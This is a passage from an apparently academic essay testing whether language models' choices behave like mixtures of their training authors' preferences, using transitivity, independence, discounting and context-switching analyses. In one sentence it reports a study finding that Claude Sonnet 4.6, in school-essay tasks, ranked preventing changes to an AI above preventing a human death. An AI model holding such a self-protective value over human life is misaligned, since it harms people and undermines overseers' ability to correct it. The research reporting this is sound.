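Many researchers instead use tests of consistency that compare choice probabilities directly. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* defines the two main ones. Suppose A is chosen over B, and B over C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to be chosen over C at least half the time, which rules out majority cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to be chosen over C at least as often as the larger of the first two rates. If those rates are 70% and 80%, A must be chosen over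 C at least 80% of the time.

The strong requirement makes sense if a chooser has one fixed score for each option and makes random errors of the same typical size for every option. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so errors should reverse that choice least often. The requirement also means that if A is chosen over one option more often than B is, A must be chosen over any other option at least as often as B is.

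A mixture of authors need not meet the strong requirement. When the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so the strong requirement is that A beat C at least 80% of the time. A beats C only 60% of the time, less often than B does, even though A usually beats B. The mixture still satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires A to beat C at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 60% of the time. The table compares the tests on this example and several others.

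| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed score per option, with errors | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 60% ABC, 20% BCA, 20% CAB | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same mixture at temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.69 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Equal shares of ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
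| Equal shares at temperature 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For up to five options, anything that passes the strong test also passes the mixture test. It is possible to pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse, as the third and fourth rows show.

A model can therefore violate strong or even weak stochastic transitivity even if every ranking it contains is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues make this point about people, and argue that researchers who treat a violation as proof of intransitive preferences wrongly assume that all variation in a person's choices is error. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper, recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individual preferences.

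Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues, in their mixture test, assume that the chooser draws a ranking at random for every choice. That assumption is questionable for people, who remember earlier choices and may keep the same ranking for a while. It suits language models better, as long as each question comes in a new conversation.

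The other weakness is that the test uses only the total for each pair. Suppose a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in half its conversations, and had the reverse preferences in the other half. It would choose each option 50% of the time in every pair and pass the test, although every conversation contained a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that data that pass could still come from a mixture of intransitive preferences. To detect such a mixture in a language model, a researcher would have to ask about all three pairs in the same conversation, where the earlier answers may influence the later ones.

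## Choices under risk and over time

The last section covered rankings of outcomes that were certain, but people also write about gambles and about rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose that every author maximises expected utility and discounts the future at a constant rate. The model's choices may still be less coherent than the authors', depending on whether it combines their preferences by sampling, voting or averaging.

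### Sampling and voting keep independence

One choice is between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100. Halving both chances gives a second choice, between a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100. The second choice mixes both original options with the same third one (getting nothing) in the same proportion, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. An expected-utility maximiser meets this requirement because, if getting nothing has zero utility, halving both chances halves both expected utilities.

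If 60% of the authors prefer the sure $40, the same 60% therefore prefer the 50% chance of $40. A model that samples its answers gives the cautious answer 60% of the time in both cases, and one that always picks the most likely answer gives it every time. Changing the temperature keeps the two rates equal because it changes equal probabilities by the same amount, so independence is a more robust test than the triangle inequality in this respect.

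Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, give the exact conditions under which random choices among gambles could come from a mixture of expected-utility maximisers. There are four:

- Mixing every gamble on the menu with the same other gamble leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
- Adding a gamble to the menu never makes an existing one more likely to win.
- A gamble that is only a mixture of others on the menu has no chance of winning.
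- Small changes in the mixing proportions cause only small changes in the choice probabilities.

The third condition suggests an easy experiment. Offer a model subsidies, a ban on coal plants, or a coin toss between the two. Every author likes one of the two policies at least as much as the toss, so apart from ties, a mixture should never pick the toss. (A bias toward the letter C could spoil this, so the researcher would have to swap the labels.)

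Scaling down the chances in a pair of gambles can also help distinguish a mixture from a single ranking with noise. Suppose a model has one utility scale and adds a random error of the same typical size to every option. Halving both chances halves the gap between the expected utilities, so errors reverse the choice more often. With the usual logistic errors, an 80% preference falls to 67% when the chances are halved and to 59% when they are quartered, whereas in a fixed-weight mixture it stays at 80%. The test is less conclusive if the errors shrink along with the stakes, because a single noisy ranking could then stay at 80% too.

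A fixed-weight mixture of expected-utility maximisers can't produce the switch that Allais described, in which people take the sure money in the first problem and the larger but less likely prize in the second. If most of a model's answers switch this way, either some of its authors break independence, as many people do, or the weights change with the question, or the model combines its authors' preferences by some method other than sampling or voting.

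### A coin toss can create a cycle

Voting keeps independence but can still produce Condorcet's cycles, and gambles can create more of them. Flood's *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* (1980) gives examples in which majority preferences are transitive until the voters may also choose lotteries over the same options. Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* had already discussed this problem.

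Lotteries can remove even the protection that single-peaked opinions provide. For example, three authors might have single-peaked opinions on the scale from subsidies through the tax to the ban, with the following utilities.

| Author | Subsidies | Tax | Ban | Coin toss between subsidies and ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Economist | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Campaigner | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |

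Majority voting ranks the three policies without a cycle. The tax beats both others by two votes to one, and the subsidies beat the ban. Adding the toss creates a cycle. The toss beats the tax, because the manufacturer and the campaigner would both rather gamble on getting their favorite. The tax beats the subsidies, and the subsidies beat the toss.

The example depends on two authors who regard the compromise tax as little better than defeat. If they valued it at 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would beat the toss and the cycle would disappear. But committed campaigners may well dislike compromise that much, so the rarity of cycles in elections gives only limited reassurance that a model choosing among gambles will avoid them.

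### Averaged prices break independence

A researcher can ask a model what each gamble is worth, instead of asking it to choose, and average the answers over many conversations. Suppose two authors have equal weight. One values a gamble at its expected payout. The other judges it by the expected square root of the payout, which makes them cautious, so they value a chance *p* of winning $*x* at *p*²*x* dollars.

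| | $40 for sure | 50% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $40 | 25% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's price | $40 | $50 | $20 | $25 |
| Cautious author's price | $40 | $25 | $10 | $6.25 |
| Mean price | $40 | $37.50 | $15 | $15.63 |

Each author is consistent. The first author always prefers the chance of $100, and the cautious author always prefers the $40, whether it is certain or a gamble. But the mean price is higher for the sure $40 in the first problem and for the chance of $100 in the second, so ranking the options by mean price violates the independence axiom.

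The reversal happens because the two authors' prices shrink at different rates. Halving the chances cuts the gap between the first author's two prices by half, from $10 to $5, but cuts the gap between the cautious author's prices by three quarters, from $15 to $3.75. The cautious author therefore decides the first comparison, and the first author decides the second.

The same reversal occurs with unequal weights, as long as the cautious author has between 40% and about 57% of the weight. At 55%, a model that chooses between the options picks the cautious one 55% of the time in both problems, but its mean price is higher for the cautious option in one problem and for the riskier option in the other. A researcher who used both methods would find an apparent conflict between the model's choices and its prices, even though both come from the same authors.

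Mu, Pomatto and colleagues note a general version of this in *Monotone Additive Statistics* (2021), for a standard family of utility functions in which a person's attitude to a gamble does not depend on their wealth. Ranking gambles by a weighted average of the prices several such people put on them violates independence unless one person has all the weight. The ranking is still transitive, because average prices are numbers, so a test for cycles would not detect the violation.

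### Averaging over time

Economists usually describe patience with a discount factor. For example, someone with a monthly factor of 0.9 values a reward a month away at 90% of its value now, and a reward two months away at 81% (0.9²). If the factor is constant, delaying two rewards equally multiplies both values by the same number, so the person's choice between them stays the same.

Now average two such people, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The mean values of a dollar after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are

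1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427

so $10 now beats $13.50 one step later, which is worth only 13.5 × 0.7 = $9.45. Delay both by two steps and the order reverses. The $10 is worth $5.30, and the $13.50 is worth $5.76. Neither person ever changes their mind. The impatient one always wants the $10, and the patient one always wants the $13.50.

The average discount rate changes because the impatient person's valuation soon makes up very little of the total. They value a dollar two steps away at 25 cents, while the patient person values it at 81 cents, and the impatient person's share keeps shrinking with longer delays. Each step therefore reduces the average valuation by a smaller proportion (30% for the first, 24% for the second, 19% for the third), until it falls at almost the same rate as the patient person's.

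Economists call this pattern present bias, and it makes a chooser exploitable. Someone due to receive $10 in two steps would pay a little to receive $13.50 in three steps instead. Two steps later, they would pay again to switch back to the $10.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group is always present-biased when it adds up its members' discounted values, all members value the rewards themselves alike, and at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward *t* steps away is 1/(1 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula researchers often use to describe individuals' present bias.

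People who decide for others also show present bias. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose streams of payments for other participants. Colored tokens represented time, and each recipient exchanged them for cash at different rates. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, fewer than 2% were consistent over time, and roughly a third behaved as if they added up the payoffs. Text written on behalf of a family or a government may therefore contain a present bias even before a model averages over many authors.

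### Why a compromise discount factor does not help

A group could try to avoid the reversal by choosing one discount factor between those of its members. Jackson and Yariv show the problem with this approach using an example of three payment streams, each lasting three steps. The streams' values, using round numbers, are as follows.

| Discount factor | 10, then 10, then 10 | 11, then 4, then 16 | 12, then 4, then 13 |
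|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present counts) | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 (all steps count equally) | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Suppose a group consists of one person with a discount factor of 0 and one with a discount factor of 1, and the group compromises on 0.5. Both people prefer the second stream to the first, but the group prefers the first. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalizes this example. If a smooth collective utility function respects unanimous preferences and is consistent over time, it must use the discount factor of one of the group's members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member's preferences determine all of the group's choices.

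Majority voting fails differently, by producing cycles. If the three rows of the table are three voters, a majority prefers the third stream to the second, the second to the first, and the first to the third. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority votes over payment streams always contain such cycles if there are at least three voters who value each payment alike, no majority shares a discount factor, and any payment stream can be an option.

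Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem on collective utility functions relies on assumptions that are too strong. It assumes that adding the same delay to every option never changes the group's ranking, and that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A group that doesn't meet the second assumption can still carry out its plans without reversals, but it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step, so impatient members gradually lose influence. In the example with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights become about 24% and 76% after two steps, and the group still prefers to wait for the $13.50, as it planned.

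*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the same idea to artificial agents. An agent can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. But it faces the same choice at every step, so it plays forever and gets the worst of the three outcomes. If it instead reduces the weight on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9 after the first step, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

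That solution requires the agent to remember how long ago it made its plan. A language model that gets each question in a new conversation has no such memory, so it would apply the original weights every time. If it averaged its authors' valuations, it could therefore show the reversal.

### Choices between two dated rewards

Sampling and voting don't produce this reversal. Each author's choice between $10 now and $13.50 a step later depends only on whether their discount factor is above 10/13.5, or about 0.74, so delaying both rewards equally doesn't change the choice. If 60% of the authors would wait, the model waits 60% of the time at every delay when it samples, and it always waits when it follows the majority. *Random Intertemporal Choice* (Lu and Saito, 2018) therefore includes a probabilistic version of this stability in its test of whether random choices could come from people with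 constant discount factors.

Majority choices between single dated rewards also avoid cycles if the authors value money alike. Each author then prefers the later reward if their discount factor is above a threshold that is the same for everyone, so the majority always agrees with the author who has the median discount factor. The cycles in Jackson and Yariv's theorem require streams of several payments.

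If a model usually takes $10 now over a larger reward later, but usually waits for the larger reward when both are delayed by the same extra time, a fixed-weight mixture of authors who each discount at a constant rate can't explain the reversal. Present bias in individual authors could explain it, and so could a single score for each option that the model had learned by averaging many people's valuations.

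Pitis extends the impossibility result to agents that choose at random, as language models do, but the extended result still doesn't support the explanation. It assumes that the agent adds up the utilities behind its objectives and makes options with a higher total exponentially more likely. This amounts to multiplying the choice probabilities that the separate objectives would give, whereas a mixture of authors averages them.

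### Adding utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that the preferences of expected-utility maximisers can be combined coherently by giving each person's utility function a weight and adding the functions up. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the total is itself an expected utility and meets all four requirements. Harsanyi also proved that no other method works if the group must meet the requirements itself and must be indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

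The two authors whose mean prices broke independence illustrate this. If both utility functions are scaled so that $100 is worth 1, the sure $40 is worth 0.4 to the first author and 0.632 to the cautious one, for a total of 1.032. The 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.5 to each, for a total of 1. Halving the chances halves both totals, so the $40 option still ranks higher.

The result still depends on how each author's utilities are scaled. If the first author's utilities counted double, the totals would be 1.432 and 1.5, and the gamble would win in both problems. Expected-utility theory provides no rule for weighting one author's utilities against another's. Pre-training does not add utilities at all, because the formula for predicting text averages the probabilities of answers without considering how strongly each author feels.

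Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) considers people who differ in both beliefs and values. Under weak unanimity conditions and some technical restrictions, the only rules that give the group one set of beliefs and one set of values are dictatorial. Under a strong unanimity condition, no such rule exists, dictatorial or otherwise. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, also by Mongin, shows that for two people this problem arises whenever their probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled version of the other, including rescaling by a negative number.

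Suppose a campaigner wants a coal ban and thinks there is an 80% chance that the country will miss its emissions target. A mine owner opposes the ban and puts that chance at 20%. A proposed law would ban coal only if the country misses the target. Both prefer this law to deciding by a coin toss, since each sees an 80% chance of getting the outcome they want. They agree on the law only because they differ on both how likely the country is to miss the target and whether coal should be banned. A chooser who averaged their probabilities to get 50% and cared equally about both people would be indifferent between the law and the coin toss.

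A group could instead add up each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own probabilities. If getting one's way is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the law scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the toss scores 1, so the group prefers the law, as both people do. Its preferences still satisfy independence and transitivity.

However, its values now depend on the facts in a way that neither person's do. If the country misses the target, a ban adds 0.8 for the campaigner and no ban adds 0.2 for the mine owner, so the group favors a ban. If the country meets the target, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8, so the group opposes a ban. Mongin points out that an observer can no longer separate such a group's beliefs from its values. A model that samples avoids this difficulty because each answer combines one author's beliefs with that author's values.

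The table compares the four methods for expected-utility maximisers who have constant discount factors, agree on the probabilities, and keep the same weights for every question.

| How the authors are combined | Transitivity | Independence | Order of two dated rewards after an equal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling an author for each answer | The more frequent answers can form a cycle | Holds | Stays the same |
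| Taking the majority answer | Can fail | Holds | Stays the same |
| Averaging stated prices | Holds | Can fail | Can reverse |
| Adding utilities | Holds | Holds | Can reverse |

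## How the prompt changes which authors the model imitates

The authors' weights in the mixture formula depend on the prompt, although the examples so far kept them the same for every question. Because a question's options are part of the prompt, asking about a different pair of policies can change whose views the model reproduces. This effect, called context switching, can produce a cycle in the model's preferences even when no vote among the authors would.

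### A cycle from two authors

Suppose an economist ranks a carbon tax first, subsidies second and a coal ban third, and a campaigner ranks them in the opposite order. With fixed weights, these two can never produce a majority cycle, because whoever has more weight wins every comparison. But a cycle can arise if economists write nearly all the texts that compare the tax with the subsidies or the subsidies with the ban, while campaigners write nearly all the texts that compare the tax with the ban.

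| Question | Likely writer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Economist (ABC) | A |
| B or C? | Economist (ABC) | B |
| A or C? | Campaigner (CBA) | C |

If the prompt makes the writer certain, the model gives these three answers every time, at any temperature. Their probabilities then add up to 3, whereas the sum for a fixed-weight mixture cannot exceed 2.

Preferences can form a cycle even when the prompt only partly switches which authors the model imitates. Suppose the two kinds of author are equally common, but economists are four times as likely as campaigners to write the first two questions, and campaigners are four times as likely to write the third. Each answer in the cycle then has a probability of 0.8, and the total of 2.4 fails the mixture test. If the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, each answer has a probability of 0.6. The majority choices still form a cycle, but the total is 1.8,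 so the model passes. Passing the mixture test therefore doesn't rule out context switching.

### What would make the idea testable

If the authors' weights can vary freely from question to question, the theory predicts nothing, because two authors can reproduce any pattern of choices among any number of options. One author can have any ranking of the options, as long as the other has the exact reverse. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time, the author who prefers A gets a weight of 73% on that question, and the weights for every other pair are set the same way.

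To make a prediction, researchers have to determine the weights from something other than the choices. If they know who wrote each training text, they can count which authors discuss which pairs. They could also try to identify the imitated author from the network's internal activity, as Andreas did with the imaginary encyclopedia, and check whether that author's ranking predicts the answer.

Another approach is to limit how the options can affect the weights. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a theory of how presentation affects choice, has a limit of this kind. Framing an option can raise its value, but the value depends only on whether that option is framed, whatever happens to the others. A similar rule for authors would be that naming an option always multiplies the odds that the writer is an economist by the same factor. With three options, three such factors can still fit any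 pattern. With four options there are six pairs and only four factors, so the rule can fail. If the authors rank the options ABCD and DCBA, for example, it requires

odds(A over B) × odds(C over D) = odds(A over C) × odds(B over D)

where the odds are the probability of the first choice divided by the probability of the second.

Researchers could also try to stop the switching by naming all three policies in every prompt before asking about two of them, or by making clear who is writing. If the cycle persisted after both changes, context switching would be a poor explanation for it.

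Chawla and colleagues ran a weaker version of this check. They kept the wording and the order of the options fixed and still found inconsistencies that a single ranking with random errors could not explain. Changes in wording therefore could not have made the model switch between authors, but the options themselves could have, since they have to change from pair to pair.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also provides some direct evidence against fixed weights. It tested each model on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation, and no model's choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings in most of its sets. These failures may not come from context switching, however, because a single majority ranking fitted better, and a sharpened mixture can follow a majority ranking while failing the mixture test.

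### Separate conversations and a single conversation

The theory makes a clearer prediction about the effect of letting a model see its earlier answers. Take Condorcet's three authors, who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal weights. If each question comes in a new conversation at temperature 1, the model can't see its earlier answers. Each answer in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A then has a probability of 2/3, so the model gives all three with a probability of (2/3)³, or 8/27. The reverse cycle has a probability of (1/3)³, or 1/27, so the total probability of a cycle is 1/3.

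In a single conversation, the earlier answers are evidence about the author. If the model first picks B over A, the author must be BCA, and that ranking determines the other two answers. If it picks A, the author could be ABC or CAB. These two disagree about B and C, so the second answer identifies the author and the third follows. No author would give all three answers in a cycle, so an ideal imitator never completes one. Similarly, in the example of the economist and the campaigner, once the model has picked the tax over the subsidies, the campaigner can't be the writer, even if the next question is one that campaigners usually ask.

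*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) gives the mathematics behind the prompt's effect on which author the model imitates. If the order of a series of observations doesn't affect their probability, predicting each one from those before it is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity behind them all, which here is the author.

The model doesn't need to choose an author in advance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object but keeps every answer consistent with the earlier ones. An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) fits this description. Researchers told models to choose secretly among ten options, and the models' later answers were spread across all ten. When the conversation stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave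 that option about 99.9% of the probability.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar game to test whether the question affects the hidden choice. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, 2, and so on. If the question has no effect on the number, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1, but for most models the total was close to 0.

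Sharpening might explain those low totals, since it pushes a 10% chance of "yes" towards zero. But lowering the temperature can't raise the total above 1. One version of GPT-4o reached 2.18 when the only numbers were 1, 2 and 3. In that case the question must have affected the answer, though perhaps only through a bias towards saying "yes".

### Experiments that keep earlier answers in view

Two teams have compared asking a model each question in a separate conversation with asking all the questions in one conversation. (*QSTN* (2025), a software package for such surveys, calls these "single-item" and "sequential" presentation.) Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models 120 statements about personality, and repeated the test three times with small changes. When they changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same rating all three times on 91% of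 the statements if its earlier answers were in the conversation, and on 45% if they were not. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that including earlier answers made the four largest models they compared more repeatable, but made the 19 smaller ones much less repeatable.

Both teams measured whether a model gives the same answers from one run to the next, mostly at temperature 0, which doesn't test the prediction about cycles. An ideal imitator at temperature 1 might answer as an economist throughout one conversation and as a campaigner throughout the next. Each conversation would be coherent, but the answers would be no more consistent between runs than before. The direct test is to ask a model about the same three pairs in both ways and count the cycles.

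In a more informative experiment, Sandhan and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with false ones, so that it appeared to have rated every statement "neither accurate nor inaccurate". Models normally chose that rating for only two or three of the 120 statements. After seeing the false answers, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time, as a good imitator of a noncommittal person would. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it only 30 to 35 times. Their usual character, probably a product of post-training, outweighed much of the evidence in the conversation.

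Real models also make mistakes that an ideal imitator would not. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of the games ended without a contradiction. Even when they told it the object and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, only 27.5% of the games ended without one. Many of the contradictions were therefore errors in comparing objects. A test for cycles needs only three compatible answers, which are much easier to give.

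### How much the surrounding text changes a model's values

Context switching requires a model's apparent values to depend on the prompt. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, showed that even irrelevant text could change these values. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 two psychology questionnaires, one on ten personal values and one on six cultural values. Before each question, they added either a short, unrelated conversation (about chess, grammar or a joke, for example) or the opening of a Wikipedia article on a type of music. In another experiment, they changed the format of the question, for example by presenting it as computer code. They asked each question separately, used 50 random orders of the answer options, and always took the model's most likely answer.

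Kovač and colleagues found that changing the topic of conversation or the format significantly shifted all 16 values they measured. Articles about music shifted all but three. Writing the questions as C++ code had the largest effect, raising the value the model placed on power by 5.86 standard deviations compared with an ordinary chat. In the human studies they used for comparison, the largest change was 0.53 standard deviations, both for young adults over eight years and for students who read a text designed to make them value kindness.

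That comparison exaggerates the difference. The human figures divide the change by the spread among people, whereas the model's figures divide it by the spread among orderings of the answer options. A model that is barely affected by the ordering will have a large effect size even if its rating moves only a little. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) made a fairer comparison by having models play many characters and checking whether the characters kept their relative positions on each value after conversations on different topics. All the models were still less stable than people.

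Kovač and colleagues attribute the shifts to the many perspectives in the training text. If they are right, the values a model expresses in each context should fit together as one person's do. The C++ result may support this, because power went up while benevolence and concern for all people went down, a combination that makes sense in a person. But the code format may instead have made the answers more random, which would also lower the scores of values the model usually rates highly and raise the scores of those it usually rates low. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that the correlations between a model's values closely matched human ones with one prompting method, but that the match depended on the prompt.

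Without added context, newer models give much more stable answers to questionnaires than older ones. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording all 18 items of a questionnaire hardly changed the average scores of eight models (a correlation of 0.99). *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found correlations of 0.954 to 0.991 between ten models' value scores in English and Chinese. Post-training may partly explain this stability. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that models that had only been pre-trained showed very little agreement between the values they favored in short answers and in long ones.

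Giving a model a different task can change its choices more than rewording the question does. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has "cooler people" or a longer life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, 37% of the comparisons between tasks showed a significant difference, versus 10% of those between rewordings and 5% of those between sampling temperatures.

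In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. The rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, though comparing the extremes of five noisy estimates inflates this figure. The average difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when writing a news article.

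The broad order of a current model's preferences is stable, but the finer details depend on the task. Preference cycles are therefore possible mainly among options that the model values about equally. But Trhlik and colleagues changed the text around the choice, whereas a cycle in an ordinary test requires the options themselves to change how much the model imitates each author. If a request for a school essay can change this, a mention of coal in one of the options might too, but their experiment doesn't show that.

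### When a different answer is reasonable

A model can have good reason to change its answer when the prompt changes. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier messages. About 45% of the answers differed materially, and those given with the full conversation scored higher for user satisfaction (3.80 out of 4, compared with 3.31). The model could learn from the earlier messages what the user needed, which changed the meaning of the last message.

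Some of Trhlik and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation. A model writing a video script speaks as the user, so when it picks the country with the cooler people, it may be guessing what the user would say. They acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A further experiment could try to do this by stating the audience and purpose in every prompt and separately asking the model what the user would want it to choose. If its choice changed while its guess stayed the same, the user's expectations would be a less likely explanation.

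This defense can explain away too much. If "the tax instead of a ban" and "the tax instead of subsidies" count as different options, no set of answers can form a cycle, so transitivity, like a theory with free weights, rules nothing out. Context should excuse a different answer only if it gives the chooser a reason for one. A paragraph about jazz gives no reason to care more about power, but the options on offer sometimes give a reason to answer differently. For example, a person who asks about only a tax and a ban may live in a country that has already rejected subsidies.

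But if the user has described the country's situation in full, and only the pair of policies changes between questions, the tax would have the same effects whichever policy it replaced. A model that switched from the economist's ranking to the campaigner's could then advise the country to pay for three policy changes that leave it with the policy it started with.

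## An experiment with simulated authors whose views are known

Real language models are trained on text from millions of authors whose beliefs nobody knows. When a model contradicts itself, researchers can't easily tell whether the authors disagreed or the model made a mistake. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by simulating groups of authors with consistent beliefs. They trained small language models on what these simulated authors wrote, then compared the models' beliefs with the authors'.

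In one of their opening examples, XLM-RoBERTa, an early language model, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. These answers form a cycle like Condorcet's. A plain error seems a more likely cause than disagreement among authors, because few authors can have believed that Paris is north of Warsaw.

### Majorities that contradict each other

When a group votes on beliefs, the results can be inconsistent, just as they can be with rankings. *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the theory of such votes, gives the example of a panel of climate experts split into three equal groups.

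| Experts | Emissions are above a certain threshold | If they are, the world will warm by at least 2°C | The world will warm by at least 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a starker case, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that they can afford it. But all three vote against buying it, because each rejects a different premise.

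Any two majorities share a member, so a majority can't accept both a statement and its negation. Three majorities may have no member in common. The dilemma therefore requires at least three statements that can't all be true, although any two of them can. One example is "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A". A Condorcet cycle is the same problem applied to preferences.

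List and Pettit point out that a group must either follow the majority on every statement and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. Pre-training pushes a model towards the first option because it doesn't penalize predictions that contradict each other.

### The simulated authors

In Betz and Richardson's experiment, simulated authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relation words. The researchers suggest thinking of the names as tennis players and the words as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each simulated author ranked some of the players by height and had no opinion about the rest. An author might write that player 2 is taller than player 1, that player 9 is shorter than player 1, and that player 2 is therefore taller than player 9. Authors wrote only what they believed, and their texts contained many short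 arguments like this one.

The 120 societies each had 5, 15 or 25 authors. In some societies the authors had no ranking in common, while in others they all agreed on the order of 25%, 50% or 75% of the players. In half the societies, authors would compare any two players they had ranked, while in the other half they compared only players less than 50 places apart. Each society produced 101,000 texts, split equally among its authors, and Betz and Richardson trained a separate small transformer on each collection. The models started with random weights, so they learned only from these texts.

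To measure a belief, the researchers gave a model two names with a blank between them and recorded the probability of "is taller than". They did no sampling, so temperature couldn't distort the result. The question also contained no clue about who was writing, as premise 2 requires. The researchers compared each probability with a vote share, counting an author as 1 for stating the comparison, 0 for stating the opposite, and 0.5 for stating neither.

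### How closely the models followed the vote

The match depended on how many authors had a view they could express. The table gives the range across societies of different sizes and types. The last column, which is the square root of the middle one, is easier to interpret.

| Share of authors with an expressible view | Mean squared deviation | Typical gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 to 0.197 | 34 to 44 |
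| Up to a third | 0.055 to 0.162 | 23 to 40 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.038 to 0.122 | 19 to 35 |
| More than two thirds | 0.010 to 0.024 | 10 to 15 |

The bottom row supports premise 1, since the models came fairly close to the vote when most authors had voted. They came closest in societies whose authors compared only nearby players. These authors made fewer distinct statements and so repeated each one more often.

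Some of these deviations would be small even for a model that answered 50% every time. If 25 authors rank the players independently, most vote shares are near 50%, so such a model would have a mean squared deviation of about 0.01. Small deviations are more meaningful for societies with many shared beliefs, where the vote share is often 0% or 100%. The same model would have a squared deviation of 0.25 on each of those comparisons.

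The larger gaps come partly from counting silent authors as 0.5. Suppose only one of five authors compares two players. The vote share is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, but every text that compares them agrees, so a good predictor should be almost certain. In the mixture formula, an author who never discusses a pair has no weight on questions about it. This may also be one reason why most of the models were more confident overall than the vote shares. (The exceptions were models trained on many authors who disagreed strongly.)

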